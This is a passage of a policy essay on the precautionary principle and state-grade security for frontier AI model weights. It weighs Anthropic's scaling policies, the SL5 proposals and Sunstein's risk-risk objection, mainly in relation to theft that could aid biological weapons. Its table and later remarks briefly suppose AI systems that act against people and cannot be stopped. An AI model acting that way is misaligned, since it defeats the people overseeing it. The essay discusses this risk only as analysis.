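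In this design, the company runs a network with no connection to the outside world. The network contains "Weight Enclaves", each in a single building, which hold the weights and the machines that use them. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so that even an undetected thief could not get the weights out in any useful time. Only people with the highest of five levels of company clearance can enter the secure areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times.

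A private company cannot vet its staff as a government can, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private vetting is good enough against this kind of attacker. They are also unsure whether anyone can secure long-distance links between sites against states. If not, training a model across several data centres might become impossible, or might require people to carry encrypted disks between sites. A company could therefore do everything in the first version and still be unable to reach SL5 without government help.

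The design has a more awkward limitation for biological risk. It allows a company to develop, train and use a model internally, but gives customers no way to connect to it. Thiergart had asked in the 2025 talk whether a company at SL5 could still run models for users at all. The models that caused Anthropic to adopt ASL-3 are products it sells. To activate SL5 for one of them, a company would have to withdraw it from the market or leave another copy outside the enclave with weaker protection, which a thief would target instead. Activating SL5 for a commercial model would therefore be expensive, even though the preparation may be cheap.

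Nevo would give most of the preparatory work to the American government. He argues that companies invest too little in security because they bear only part of the harm from a theft, and because a company that spends heavily when its competitors don't falls behind them. When Nevo wrote, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that substantially increased someone's ability to cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measures for models that made biological terrorism significantly more likely.

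Under the plan, the White House would coordinate two to three years of work on software, hardware, personnel and facilities, and government teams would regularly attack the results to test them. For the facilities, agencies would begin with a feasibility study and then build small pilot sites that could run models but not train them. These sites could also take in a model found after training to need the highest protection. Full-scale data centres, which would cost tens of billions of dollars, would follow only if the prototypes succeeded. Nevo argues that developing these tools does not in itself slow AI progress. That is plausible for studies and prototypes, but using the tools might slow it.

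Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* against people who believe that nobody can protect AI systems from sophisticated state attackers, or that protecting them would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He calls these people "security doomers" but concedes several of their points. An attacker has many ways in and needs only one to work. No leading company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so none could accept a measure that halved its speed or drove its researchers to a rival. Requiring security clearances for everyone would exclude many of the non-citizens on whom American companies depend.

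Brundage proposes concentrating security on model weights. People can easily carry algorithmic ideas out of a building in their heads, and Brundage suspects that protecting most of these ideas would cost too much. The weights of a large model, by contrast, take up terabytes, and almost nobody who uses the model needs direct access to them. A company can therefore keep them on a secure system that lets only approved kinds of traffic in and out. It could balance security and convenience separately for each model, and leave some models open. As a precedent, Brundage points to the private keys behind internet encryption, which companies routinely keep safe although billions of people rely on them every day. Governments and companies could also share the costs, for example by paying for research on chips that protect weights while in use.

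The comparison with encryption keys is encouraging but incomplete. A key is tiny and can stay inside one small device, while a frontier model has to run across many chips at once. Brundage acknowledged that the chip protections available at the time did not work for production-size models. A year or so later, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in the leading commercial chips, and the makers did not claim that these chips could withstand physical attacks.

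Protecting only some models also avoids less inconvenience in biology than it might elsewhere. If the models to protect are those that could help a novice make a weapon, they already include Anthropic's most powerful models, by its own assessment. Older and weaker models would be exempt, but the flagship products, where security is most inconvenient, would still be covered.

### How much security is proportionate

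Critics can reply that this position depends entirely on what counts as "proportionate". The weak principle removes one excuse for delay, but a developer that accepts it may still stop at SL3, continue to SL5 or settle somewhere in between, and call any of these choices proportionate.

Anthropic's interpretation of its own policy illustrates the difficulty. In the safeguards report, the company wrote that the danger of AI helping individuals to make such weapons was "not yet empirically established" and that nobody could quantify it from solid real-world statistics. It had promised to make its models robust to persistent misuse, and took this to mean placing significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm. A stricter reading would have required it to block unlikely paths too, or to make its safeguards completely effective. Anthropic rejected that reading because its policy called for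 "proportional" and "iterative" management of risk, and because the burden of extreme measures would be too great for what they achieved. The passage is about the hosted model, but the same problem arises in securing weights. Without an estimate of a measure's benefit, nobody can show that its burden is disproportionate. Another company could choose a higher or lower security level on the same evidence.

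Defenders can answer that the early steps do not require a precise estimate of the risk. Suppose, again for illustration, that a design study costs a tenth of a unit and would shorten the later gap by six months. If uplift is large, those six months are worth 10 units, so the study pays for itself when *p* is above about 1 per cent. People who put *p* at 2 per cent and people who put it at 40 per cent can agree to commission it. They would still disagree about the full programme, which requires *p* to exceed 20 per cent if the developer must commit to it in advance. The weak principle is therefore a fairly good guide to work that is slow and cheap, such as feasibility studies, pilot sites and negotiations with chip makers. The developer still needs an estimate of the risk to decide on a data centre costing tens of billions.

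An option also needs a rule for when to use it. ASL-3 had a rough one, a threshold that Anthropic had to show its model was well below. The SL5 Task Force lets each organisation decide which models require SL5 and when to activate it. Nevo leaves open whether governments would require companies to adopt the new tools, pay them to do so or rely on volunteers. A developer could prepare in good faith and then decide every year that activation would be disproportionate, and the competition Nevo describes would give it a reason to do so. Proponents could reduce this danger by agreeing in advance which test results would oblige a developer to begin construction or move a model into an enclave. Faisal reports that Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks companies could do much more for their security and should have to.

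## The strong precautionary case: no dangerous model without state-grade security

People who hold the strong precautionary view would let a developer create a model that might give large biological uplift only after the developer had either put state-grade security in place or shown that the model would be safe without it. They would not let the developer decide when that security is worth activating.

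The published arguments closest to this rule mainly concern human extinction and rivalry between states. The biological case needs steps of its own.

### From a possible pandemic to a duty of proof

The strongest version of the argument runs as follows:

1. A deliberately started pandemic could kill people on a scale that nobody could repair or compensate.
2. Once a thief has copied the weights, nobody can recall them or restore the safeguards around the hosted model.
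3. Nobody can estimate reliably how likely such an attack is.
4. The developer imposes the risk on people who have not agreed to it.
5. Whoever imposes a risk of this kind on others should first show that it is acceptable. The developer should therefore show that the weights are safe or not create them.

Sunstein's objection that strong precaution forbids everything is weaker here, because the rule would cover only models that might help to cause a pandemic. Most AI development would be unaffected, though the rule would restrict AI companies' flagship products.

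The rule has to apply from the start of training because a company can withdraw a hosted product when it discovers a danger but cannot recover stolen weights. If the rule took effect only at release, a thief could copy the weights before anyone knew how dangerous they were. The developer must therefore either predict the model's abilities before training begins or train and test it in a facility that already has the required security.

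Estimating the risk requires multiplying at least four probabilities: that the model gives large uplift, that a thief gets the weights, that the weights reach someone who wants to use them for a weapon, and that the attempt succeeds. Suppose each estimate could be three times too high or too low. If all four were wrong in the same direction, the product would be wrong by a factor of 81. Independent errors would partly cancel, but a typical error would still be around a factor of nine, which is enough to turn a clear case for state-grade security into a clear case against it.

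The developer also bears only a small part of the harm. In the earlier example, state-grade security cost 10 units and averted 70 units of expected harm if uplift was large. A company cannot lose more than it is worth, so suppose it would bear a twentieth of the damage from an attack. The security would then save the company 3.5 units and cost it 10, so the company would have no financial reason to buy it even if it knew uplift was large. This is a reason to place the burden of proof on the developer and to have someone else judge the proof.

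The claim that the developer imposes the risk on others is weaker than for a polluting factory, because many of the people at risk may also benefit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), expects AI to bring great gains in medicine and in reducing poverty. Defenders of the strong view can reply that the company still chooses the risk for everyone and takes a much larger share of the profit than anyone else.

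A developer could meet the duty by showing, through a trial agreed in advance, that the model gives novices and experts little help. It could also remove dangerous biology from the training data and show that a thief could not easily put it back. Otherwise it would need state-grade security, and the effect would depend on the level required. Nobody has yet built SL5, so requiring it would amount to a moratorium on every model that fails the other tests. If SL4 were enough, a well-funded developer might meet it after a shorter delay.

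### Extinction, national rivalry and biology

*Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, a 2024 article by the law professor Matthew Tokson for the legal site Lawfare, argues that where a new technology carries a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, regulators should choose the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad, a rule known as maximin. The article responds to *AI Snake Oil*, which held that governments should not restrict AI on the basis of risks that nobody can quantify. Tokson replies that regulators have long acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact probabilities.

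Tokson is concerned with human extinction through AI that escapes control, and recommends a much milder remedy than the strong rule. Tokson calls SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on the largest developers, a small step in the right direction. Tokson also thinks that experts can estimate the risk of extinction by multiplying the probabilities of its components, and allows that the benefits of AI might outweigh its harms. This is in some tension with the argument's use of maximin, which is unnecessary for someone who can make such estimates. The best reply is that rough estimates may be good enough to show that a threat is realistic, but not to weigh costs against benefits.

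*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law obliges states to regulate AI that might cause extinction. It bases this duty on the human right to life and on the precautionary principle, which it argues is a general principle of international law. It acknowledges that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact content. Its version is closer to Rio than to Wingspread, because it argues that scientific uncertainty cannot excuse inaction and it places the duty on governments. A developer would have to prove safety only if a government required it.

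The right to life seems to cover a man-made pandemic as well as extinction, so the legal argument could extend to biology. But a government could then meet its duty with vaccines, disease surveillance or laboratory controls instead of requiring state-grade security for weights. As evidence of the risk, Tokson cites a survey in which most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10 per cent or more, and Druzin and colleagues cite another expert survey in which over a third thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war. Neither result shows how much a stolen model would help someone make a pathogen.

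Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called in 2024 for the United States to lock down its AI companies. He mainly feared that China would steal a model able to do AI research just as such models were about to speed up progress, and so wipe out the American lead. He argued that the United States would have time to make the technology safe if it led by a year or two, but not if it led by only a month or two. He wanted isolated data centres for running models as well as training them, intensive vetting of staff and regular test attacks by American intelligence. One security expert had told him that even a crash programme by a private company would probably not stop China if the theft were its top priority, and that only something close to a government project might reduce the chance of theft to below 10 per cent.

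Biological weapons are a secondary concern in this argument. Aschenbrenner warned that stolen superintelligence could spread new weapons of mass destruction to dozens of rogue states, but he thought the theft of 2024's models mattered little. He considered it more urgent to protect the ideas behind training than the weights, the reverse of Brundage's priority. For biology, Brundage's order makes more sense, because someone who wants help with a weapon doesn't need to train a model if they can steal one.

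Aschenbrenner accepted that strict security might slow American research by 10 per cent, since the alternative was to let a rival take all of it. But he didn't propose that companies stop training until the security was ready. He argued that if the country started work on security too late, it would face a bad choice between stopping and pressing on while letting China take the results. His argument therefore supports starting early, as the weak view does, and gives a reason against the wait that the strong view requires.

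| Ground | Harm feared | When theft starts to matter | Effect of not training the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | A mass-casualty attack with help from a stolen copy | When the model gives large uplift | Removes one source of help, though a thief may find another |
| Loss of control | AI that acts against people and that nobody can stop | When a thief could run a dangerous model with fewer precautions | Avoids the danger from that model |
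| National rivalry | A hostile state gains a decisive advantage | When the model could automate AI research | May give the rival the lead |

Someone who accepts all three grounds has more reasons for state-grade security than someone who accepts one. But the three grounds should not be counted together as support for the strong rule, because people who worry about national rivalry may want the security but oppose the pause. The grounds also call for different alternatives. Removing biology from the training data could reduce biological misuse, but it would not stop a rival from using the model to automate its research.

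### How close Anthropic came

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. The first version, from September 2023, required stricter safeguards for more capable models. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, the company wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind.

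In October 2024 Anthropic replaced tests fixed in advance with a requirement that it make an affirmative case that each model was far enough below the danger thresholds. It thus took on the burden of proof that the Wingspread Statement would place on it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the framework as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

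The policy came closest to the strong rule in March 2025, when Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic expected such models to need ASL-4, the standard above ASL-3, with security intended to stop state-level thieves. Together with the commitment not to train or deploy without safeguards, this nearly amounted to a ban on such models until their weights had state-grade security.

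Anthropic's policy still differed from the strong rule. Anthropic judged its own evidence, could amend the policy, and had not yet set out in detail what ASL-4 would require. It also reserved this level of security for models that would help state programmes, and considered ASL-3 sufficient for models that would help novices.

Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. The new version separated what the company would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. State-grade security became one of the recommendations to the industry, and the company writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It kept some promises to delay that depend on what its competitors do, but dropped the general commitment. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit.

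Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. For models that could help novices with known weapons, the company recommends only precautions against "opportunistic theft", such as central control over outside applications and software updates.

A model crosses the threshold for novel weapons if it can replace scarce human experts. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. Without the model, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists to develop a weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. For such models, the company recommends protection that would make catastrophic harm from stolen weights unlikely, even against well-resourced attackers. It writes that this "would likely mean security roughly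 in line with RAND SL4".

That is lower than SL5, but Anthropic adds that the right level depends on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible system of governance. SL4 might not be enough if a leading state were willing to make the theft a top priority. If that state had joined an enforceable agreement on AI safety, it might no longer count as a threat, and a lower level might be enough.

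Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 but commits itself to less. When one of its models crosses the threshold for novel weapons, the company has promised to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and advise policymakers on detecting them. The ASL-3 standard does not cover state programmes aimed at the company.

The difference soon mattered in practice, though for AI research and not for biology. Version 3.4 also recommends roughly SL4 for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic stated in a securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Security reviews that the company disputes rated its security no higher than SL3. Version 2.2 had a similar threshold for dramatic acceleration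 and called for at least ASL-4 security. If that version had still applied, Anthropic would probably have had to choose between pausing and breaching its policy less than nine months after the rewrite.

### Karnofsky's defence of the change

Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who worked on the policy, has given the fullest defence of the new approach. He did not regard a long voluntary pause as a core goal of such policies. He had hoped that if governments came to take AI risk seriously, they would treat companies' practices as a minimum for regulation. If governments did not take the risk seriously, he thought voluntary policies might be the best protection available.

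Karnofsky's most practical reason is that he saw no plausible way to reach the required security in time without a pause. Estimates that SL5 would take two to three years to achieve support his view, since Anthropic has been releasing new models every few months.

But the original policy provided for a pause in this situation. A company that promises to stop if its safeguards fall behind cannot easily justify withdrawing the promise by saying that they have fallen behind. Some safety researchers had already doubted that the promise would hold. Well before the rewrite, one argued that the policy did not strictly require a pause, that Anthropic was unlikely to pause in practice, and that its presentation of the policy had misled people. On that view, version 3.0 was more candid than the earlier versions, which had provided less protection than they appeared to.

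Karnofsky also expected much of the evidence to fall into a grey zone, where tests neither establish nor rule out a danger. This has happened with models' ability to do AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out one of its thresholds with confidence, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

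A supporter of the strong principle would answer that it is meant for cases where the evidence is ambiguous. If a developer cannot show that its model is below the threshold, it must treat the model as above it, as Anthropic did with ASL-3. The rule is clear, but a company's staff and investors, or a government, might not accept a pause of several years on such evidence. Anthropic could be cautious about ASL-3 because the safeguards were fairly inexpensive. Acting on the same ambiguous result would be much harder if doing so stopped the company from training its next model.

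Karnofsky is concerned about pressure on risk assessments. If finding a model dangerous would halt the company, the assessors have a strong reason to find it safe, or to define the threshold so that the model doesn't reach it, which could make the assessments less honest.

Requirements can change when they are about to take effect. In May 2025, the month it activated the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic widened the group of insiders that ASL-3 security does not have to stop. Anthropic explains that the danger from novices depends on large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a jailbreak than from a theft, and that few employees could steal the weights. This reasoning is coherent, and the change does not prove that anyone gave in to pressure. But an outsider cannot easily tell whether the company corrected an excessive requirement or weakened it to one it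 could meet.

Karnofsky's point about pressure is persuasive, but it is mainly an argument against letting developers judge themselves. An outside body could decide whether the evidence was good enough, and would lose no revenue if it ordered a pause. Anthropic reaches much the same conclusion in version 3.4, writing that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate.

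### One company or all of them

Anthropic's official reason for the rewrite is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the paused developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but considered it likely enough to prepare for. In June 2026, according to Quartz (2026), Anthropic added that a pause by a single company would only change who leads. It thought a credible slowdown would require several leading developers, in more than one country, to stop on the same terms and be able to check on each other.

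State-grade security at one developer may do little to reduce the overall risk of a leak if other developers have equally dangerous models. Suppose, for illustration, that five developers have models equally useful to someone making a biological weapon, and that each has an independent 10 per cent chance of losing its weights in a given year. The chance that at least one set leaks is 41 per cent. If one developer adopts state-grade security and reduces its own chance to 2 per cent, the overall chance falls only to 36 per cent. If that developer does not train its model at all, the overall chance is 34 per cent. If all five developers reduce their own chances to 2 per cent, it falls to 10 per cent. The benefit of acting alone is even smaller if thieves turn from the protected developer to an easier target.

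When one developer is well ahead, however, its model is the only one worth stealing, and the developer can remove nearly all of this risk by securing the model or holding it back until its competitors catch up. The case for unilateral restraint is therefore strongest for the leading company, although it also has the most to lose commercially.

In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley defends Anthropic's position with a simple argument about advanced AI in general. If a company thinks things have an 80 per cent chance of going well when it leads and 60 per cent when a competitor does, it should not stop alone. This assumes that nobody would follow its example. If a general slowdown would go well 95 per cent of the time, stopping alone is the better choice when the chance that it persuades everyone else to slow down exceeds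 about 57 per cent. Amodei believes that good practices at one company spread to others through recruitment, customers and the press, which implies that the chance is above zero, but putting it above one half would require great confidence in the influence of one company's example.

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed its next model, mainly to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developer intends. The company moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. No incident prompted the decision, and Amodei said the company would extend the delay if its progress by January was unsatisfactory.

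The delay follows the logic of the strong view in a very mild form. The company put off creating new weights until it could guard them better, but six weeks is about a twentieth of the time that campaigners expect SL5 to take, and Anthropic decides for itself when it has done enough. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, points out that the company did not pause smaller-scale research, which will let it recover some of the lost time. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the pause was just a natural gap between training runs. The share price showed no immediate commercial penalty. It rose roughly 7 per cent at the opening, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, though one morning's trading is little guide to how investors would react to a two-year delay.

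Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he now wants the law to impose conditional pauses. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he discussed two ways to slow the field. Governments could limit the computing power that goes into AI research, or block the training and deployment of new models until developers had matching safeguards. Amodei prefers the second approach because it rewards companies for making their technology safer, and he suggests that Congress could let a federal centre decide when a pause is warranted. If the required safeguards included state-grade security, this would put the strong rule into law.

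Anthropic's retreat is good evidence that a company will not keep to the strong rule on its own when its competitors are close behind. It is much weaker evidence against a law that binds them all, because such a law would remove the commercial advantage of ignoring the rule and take the final judgement away from the developer.

Karnofsky's other difficulties would remain under a law. A regulator would face the same ambiguous tests as the company, and the security would take just as long to build. An American law would also leave Chinese developers free to continue. Amodei estimates that the American lead over them is rarely more than six to twelve months, so a pause of two to three years to build SL5 would outlast that lead by at least a year. Unless China accepted a similar rule, American legislators would have to give up the lead, settle for security that companies could build faster, or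 start the work long before the rule took effect.

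## The risk-risk objection and the replies to it

Sunstein's general objection to strong precaution is that precautions carry risks too. Anthropic's worry that a lone pause would give the lead to less careful companies is an instance of this objection. In weight security, the target risk (the one the measure is meant to reduce) is a biological attack aided by stolen weights. The countervailing risks, which the measure creates or increases, may include slower safety research, deeper secrecy and a more intense race.

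### Why strong precaution forbids every option

The argument in Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, has four steps:

1. A strong precautionary principle requires strict controls on anything that might cause serious harm, even if the evidence is speculative and the controls are expensive.
2. The controls might cause serious harm too. They may deprive people of something that saves lives, push them towards a dangerous substitute, or make them poorer and therefore less healthy.
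3. Doing nothing might also cause serious harm, which is why somebody proposed the controls.
4. The principle therefore forbids the controls, the absence of controls and every compromise between them.

Sunstein assumes that a threat must have some scientific plausibility to warrant precaution. That standard is low, and the side effects of a precaution often meet it too.

One of his examples is arsenic in American drinking water. The Clinton administration wanted to lower the limit from 50 to 10 parts per billion. In the worst case, the old limit might lead to more than 100 deaths a year. The new limit would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. It might also drive people from expensive public water to private wells, which contain high levels of arsenic.

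The expense might cause deaths by reducing incomes. Sunstein cites estimates that one person dies for every $7 million, $15 million or $50 million of regulatory spending, though he endorses none of them. At those rates, spending $200 million a year would cause about 29, 13 or 4 deaths annually. If the new limit prevented 100 deaths a year, it would prevent more than it caused on all three estimates. If it prevented six, it would cause more than it prevented on two of them. A regulator can choose by comparing such figures, but asking which option is cautious will not help.

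In another example, closer to security, US Navy exercises may harm marine mammals, but suspending the exercises may leave the country less prepared for war.

The same reasoning applies to the strong rule for AI models. A developer that trains a powerful model under ordinary security risks a theft and a biological attack. If it waits several years for SL5, a less careful competitor may take the lead and new medicines may arrive later. If it trains the model on an isolated network, its safety researchers may work more slowly and outsiders may find it harder to check its work. If it never trains the model, it loses whatever protection the model could have provided against diseases, including natural ones. Each option could plausibly contribute to many deaths, so a rule that forbids anything that might plausibly do so forbids all of them.

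Why, then, do so many people find the principle helpful? Sunstein thinks that they see only some of the risks, for five psychological reasons:

- **Loss aversion.** People mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. A stolen model looks worse than a vaccine that nobody develops.
- **Belief in a benign nature.** People tend to expect danger from technology and safety from nature, although natural pandemics have killed millions.
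- **Availability.** People worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. Since COVID-19, a pandemic is easier to picture than a gap in alignment research.
- **Probability neglect.** People concentrate on how bad an outcome would be and forget to ask how likely it is.
- **System neglect.** People look at one problem and miss what the solution does elsewhere. Sunstein considers this the most common reason.

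The applications to AI are conjectures, since the psychology can explain why people might overlook a risk but can't show whether the risk is large. People can also err towards too little precaution. Sunstein acknowledges that officials are often short-sighted and that many people are unrealistically optimistic, so a push for precaution may correct their judgement. An AI company also has a strong reason to notice the cost of security, because it pays that cost itself.

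*Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener 1998) puts more of the blame on institutions. A study of more than 30,000 hospital records in New York State found iatrogenic injuries, meaning those caused by medical care, in 3.7 per cent of hospital stays, and 72.3 per cent of these injuries did not result from a doctor's error. Wiener traces the problem mainly to poor sharing of information between parts of a hospital, and sees a similar division of responsibility in government. An AI company might likewise make its security team responsible for thefts and its research team responsible for delays, but make nobody responsible for how a foreign government reacts.

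Such gaps may be wider in national security. Stern and Wiener observed in *Precaution Against Terrorism* that the United States had a process for reviewing precautions against health and environmental risks but none for counterterrorism and national security measures, and they called for one. Without it, a government could order state-grade security without any official having to examine the side effects.

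### Four kinds of tradeoff

In their 1995 book *Risk vs. Risk*, Wiener and the policy analyst John Graham classified countervailing risks by whether the harm is of the same type as the target risk and whether it falls on the same people. Esty's *What's the Risk in Risk?* sets out the four resulting kinds. The last column gives examples from weight security.

| Kind | Type of harm | People affected | Possible example |
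|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | Same | Same | Thieves turn to a less protected developer whose model is just as useful for making a weapon. |
| Substitution | Different | Same | Slower alignment research makes it more likely that people lose control of an AI system. |
| Transfer | Same | Different | A secretive developer shares warnings about biological threats only with its own government, so other countries are less prepared. |
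| Transformation | Different | Different | A race leads to a war between two states, which mainly harms their own populations. |

Slower safety research, secrecy and racing can each fall under more than one heading. Slower safety research is mainly a substitution, but it becomes an offset if the delayed work would have improved the classifiers that block biological misuse. Secrecy is a transfer when it withholds biological warnings, and a transformation when it lets the people who control a powerful model use it against employees or citizens undetected. Racing produces an offset if competitors neglect to secure their own weights, and a substitution if they neglect alignment.

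An offset is the easiest to assess because the analyst can subtract one chance of a biological attack from another. A substitution requires comparing different harms, and a transfer raises a question of fairness even when the total risk falls. It is harder to tell who bears the harm here than in Sunstein's case of a pesticide ban that protects consumers but endangers farmers, because a pandemic could reach almost anyone.

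Airbags show why a net saving of lives may not be enough to justify a measure. According to American figures from 1997 that Wiener cites, driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. Both saved more people than they killed, but passenger-side airbags killed one child for about every five people they saved.

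Safety experts later found that they could reduce both risks by moving children to the back seat and designing airbags that adjust to the passenger. In *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, Wiener (2020) calls such a change a "risk-superior move" and wants regulators to look for one before accepting a tradeoff. A hardware limit on outgoing data might be a risk-superior move for model weights if it stopped a thief from copying them and left researchers free to use the model. RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits are cheap or severely disruptive, so nobody can yet count on them to reduce both risks.

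Wiener also warns against exaggerating side effects. Workers who remove asbestos may be injured, but they would have faced some danger in other jobs, so only the difference in risk counts. Similarly, if state-grade security delays an experiment by a month, the loss is smaller than if it prevents the experiment, and there may be no loss if the work moves to another laboratory.

### Sunstein on maximin and unknown probabilities

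A defender of precaution may answer that comparing risks requires probabilities that nobody has. In later work, Sunstein discusses this problem as "Knightian uncertainty", named after the economist Frank Knight, in which people can identify the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. One of Sunstein's examples is the chance that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years. He sees no sound basis for deciding whether it is 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent.

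He considers four objections to using maximin in such cases:

- **The rule is trivial.** If a precaution costs almost nothing and removes a possible catastrophe, anyone would take it. Sunstein finds that real disputes rarely look like this, because the precaution usually has serious costs and risks.
- **The rule assumes infinite aversion to risk.** Sunstein rejects this objection. It would apply if people knew that the catastrophe was extremely unlikely, but under Knightian uncertainty they do not.
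- **Uncertainty does not exist.** Some economists hold that people's choices reveal the probabilities they assign. Sunstein replies that the choices of his two Labradors reveal probabilities too, which does not mean that the dogs know how likely anything is.
- **Uncertainty is rare.** Sunstein largely accepts this. Regulators can often give at least a range, such as 1 to 5 per cent, but he thinks that truly uncertain cases do arise.

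His main criticism is that eliminating the worst outcomes of AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. Gardiner's version of maximin applies only where people care little about the gains they forgo, so it would not justify stopping AI development in general. People would give up much less under state-grade security if customers could still use the model. But the first version of the SL5 standard allows customers no access, so the loss would be large for a commercial model.

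Maximin also fails when there are many possible catastrophes. Sunstein imagines a society that faces a long list of catastrophes with unknown probabilities, along with other very bad dangers that have up to a 90 per cent chance of happening. If the society spends everything it can on the first catastrophe, it may have nothing left for the dangers that are almost certain to happen.

He proposes asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and what people lose by avoiding it. Suppose one option could yield from −5 to 10 and another from −6 to 15. Maximin selects the first. That makes sense if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but makes little sense if it is trivial. Answering these questions requires a rough idea of how large the differences are, but doesn't require probabilities.

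Break-even analysis may be enough when the range of benefits is known. Sunstein gives the example of a cybersecurity rule that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion, which makes it worthwhile even at the low end. State-grade security is harder to justify this way on biological grounds. If uplift is negligible, the security prevents no biological harm, so the lower bound of its benefits is zero until there is evidence for a higher one.

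Sunstein's later position is closer to that of the advocates of precaution than his early work might suggest. He thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and it would be imprudent to wait and learn. He does not think any simple rule can decide the hardest cases.

### How far the replies succeed

The easiest reply is that the objection applies only to strong, general versions of the principle. Sunstein agrees, calling the weak versions "unobjectionable and important". A developer can apply the Rio principle both to theft and to the side effects of security without contradicting itself, and the objection does not rule out early design work for SL5. In *Defending the Precautionary Principle Against Three Criticisms*, Ahteensuu (2007) likewise argues that neither the charge of incoherence nor that of harmful side effects justifies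 abandoning the principle altogether.

The strong view is harder to defend, because it restricts development until someone shows that development is safe. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel examines several ways to rescue such a principle and finds most of them inadequate.

One reply is to require a minimum level of evidence before the principle applies. Steel finds this proposal in several works, including *Five charges against the precautionary principle* (Sandin, Peterson and colleagues, 2002). Such a minimum excludes fanciful side effects, such as the vengeful god in the reply to Pascal. But if there is enough evidence both that stolen weights could cause a pandemic and that a race could cause a disaster, the principle still forbids both courses.

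Per Sandin has also argued that a precaution is always against some particular danger. On this view, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics is taking a precaution against infection, and the spread of resistant bacteria is a separate matter. Steel objects that there is no good reason to leave resistance out of the decision. Similarly, SL5 is a precaution against the theft of model weights, but that alone is not enough to decide whether to build it.

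A third reply relies on the common view that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. On that view, a regulator might worry more about a dangerous product than about the benefits lost by banning it. Steel answers that a government acts when it regulates, so it is responsible for the harm its rules do. His answer has less force against a company that voluntarily decides not to train a model, since the company is only refraining from acting. The third reply therefore supports voluntary restraint better than a law.

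Gardiner avoids the paralysis by limiting maximin to cases where the precaution secures an acceptable outcome without giving up much. This excludes precautions that might bring an equal catastrophe. Steel considers this approach coherent but not very useful, because its conditions make the decision so easy that rival rules give the same answer. The conditions offer little guidance when a precaution is expensive or unreliable, and SL5 is both.

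Steel's own solution is a consistency test. A version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also forbid that precaution. The version "restrict anything that could plausibly lead to mass death" calls for state-grade security around a dangerous model, but it fails the test if that security could plausibly start a reckless race, because it would then call for restricting the security too. Another version applies only where controlled trials or other direct evidence point to a catastrophe. If trials showed large uplift and nobody had comparable evidence about races, this version would require the security without forbidding it. A design study would pass under either version, because it is hard to see how a few engineers drawing up plans could cause mass death.

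The test rules out plain contradictions, but it can be too easy to pass. A rule that demands trials will nearly always favour state-grade security, because trials can measure uplift but nobody can run a trial of an international race. A critic could favour the other side by counting only historical precedents, so anyone who uses the test also needs to justify their choice of evidence.

The meaning of "catastrophe" is just as open to dispute. Steel argues that a carbon tax passes because it would reduce the world's output by only 1 to 3.5 per cent by 2050, which is not an economic catastrophe, while climate change could harm many millions of people. Neil Manson, in a review of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, replies that Steel never explains how to recognise an economic catastrophe or compare it with a medical one. For AI, someone would have to decide whether a two-year delay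 in new medicines counts as catastrophic.

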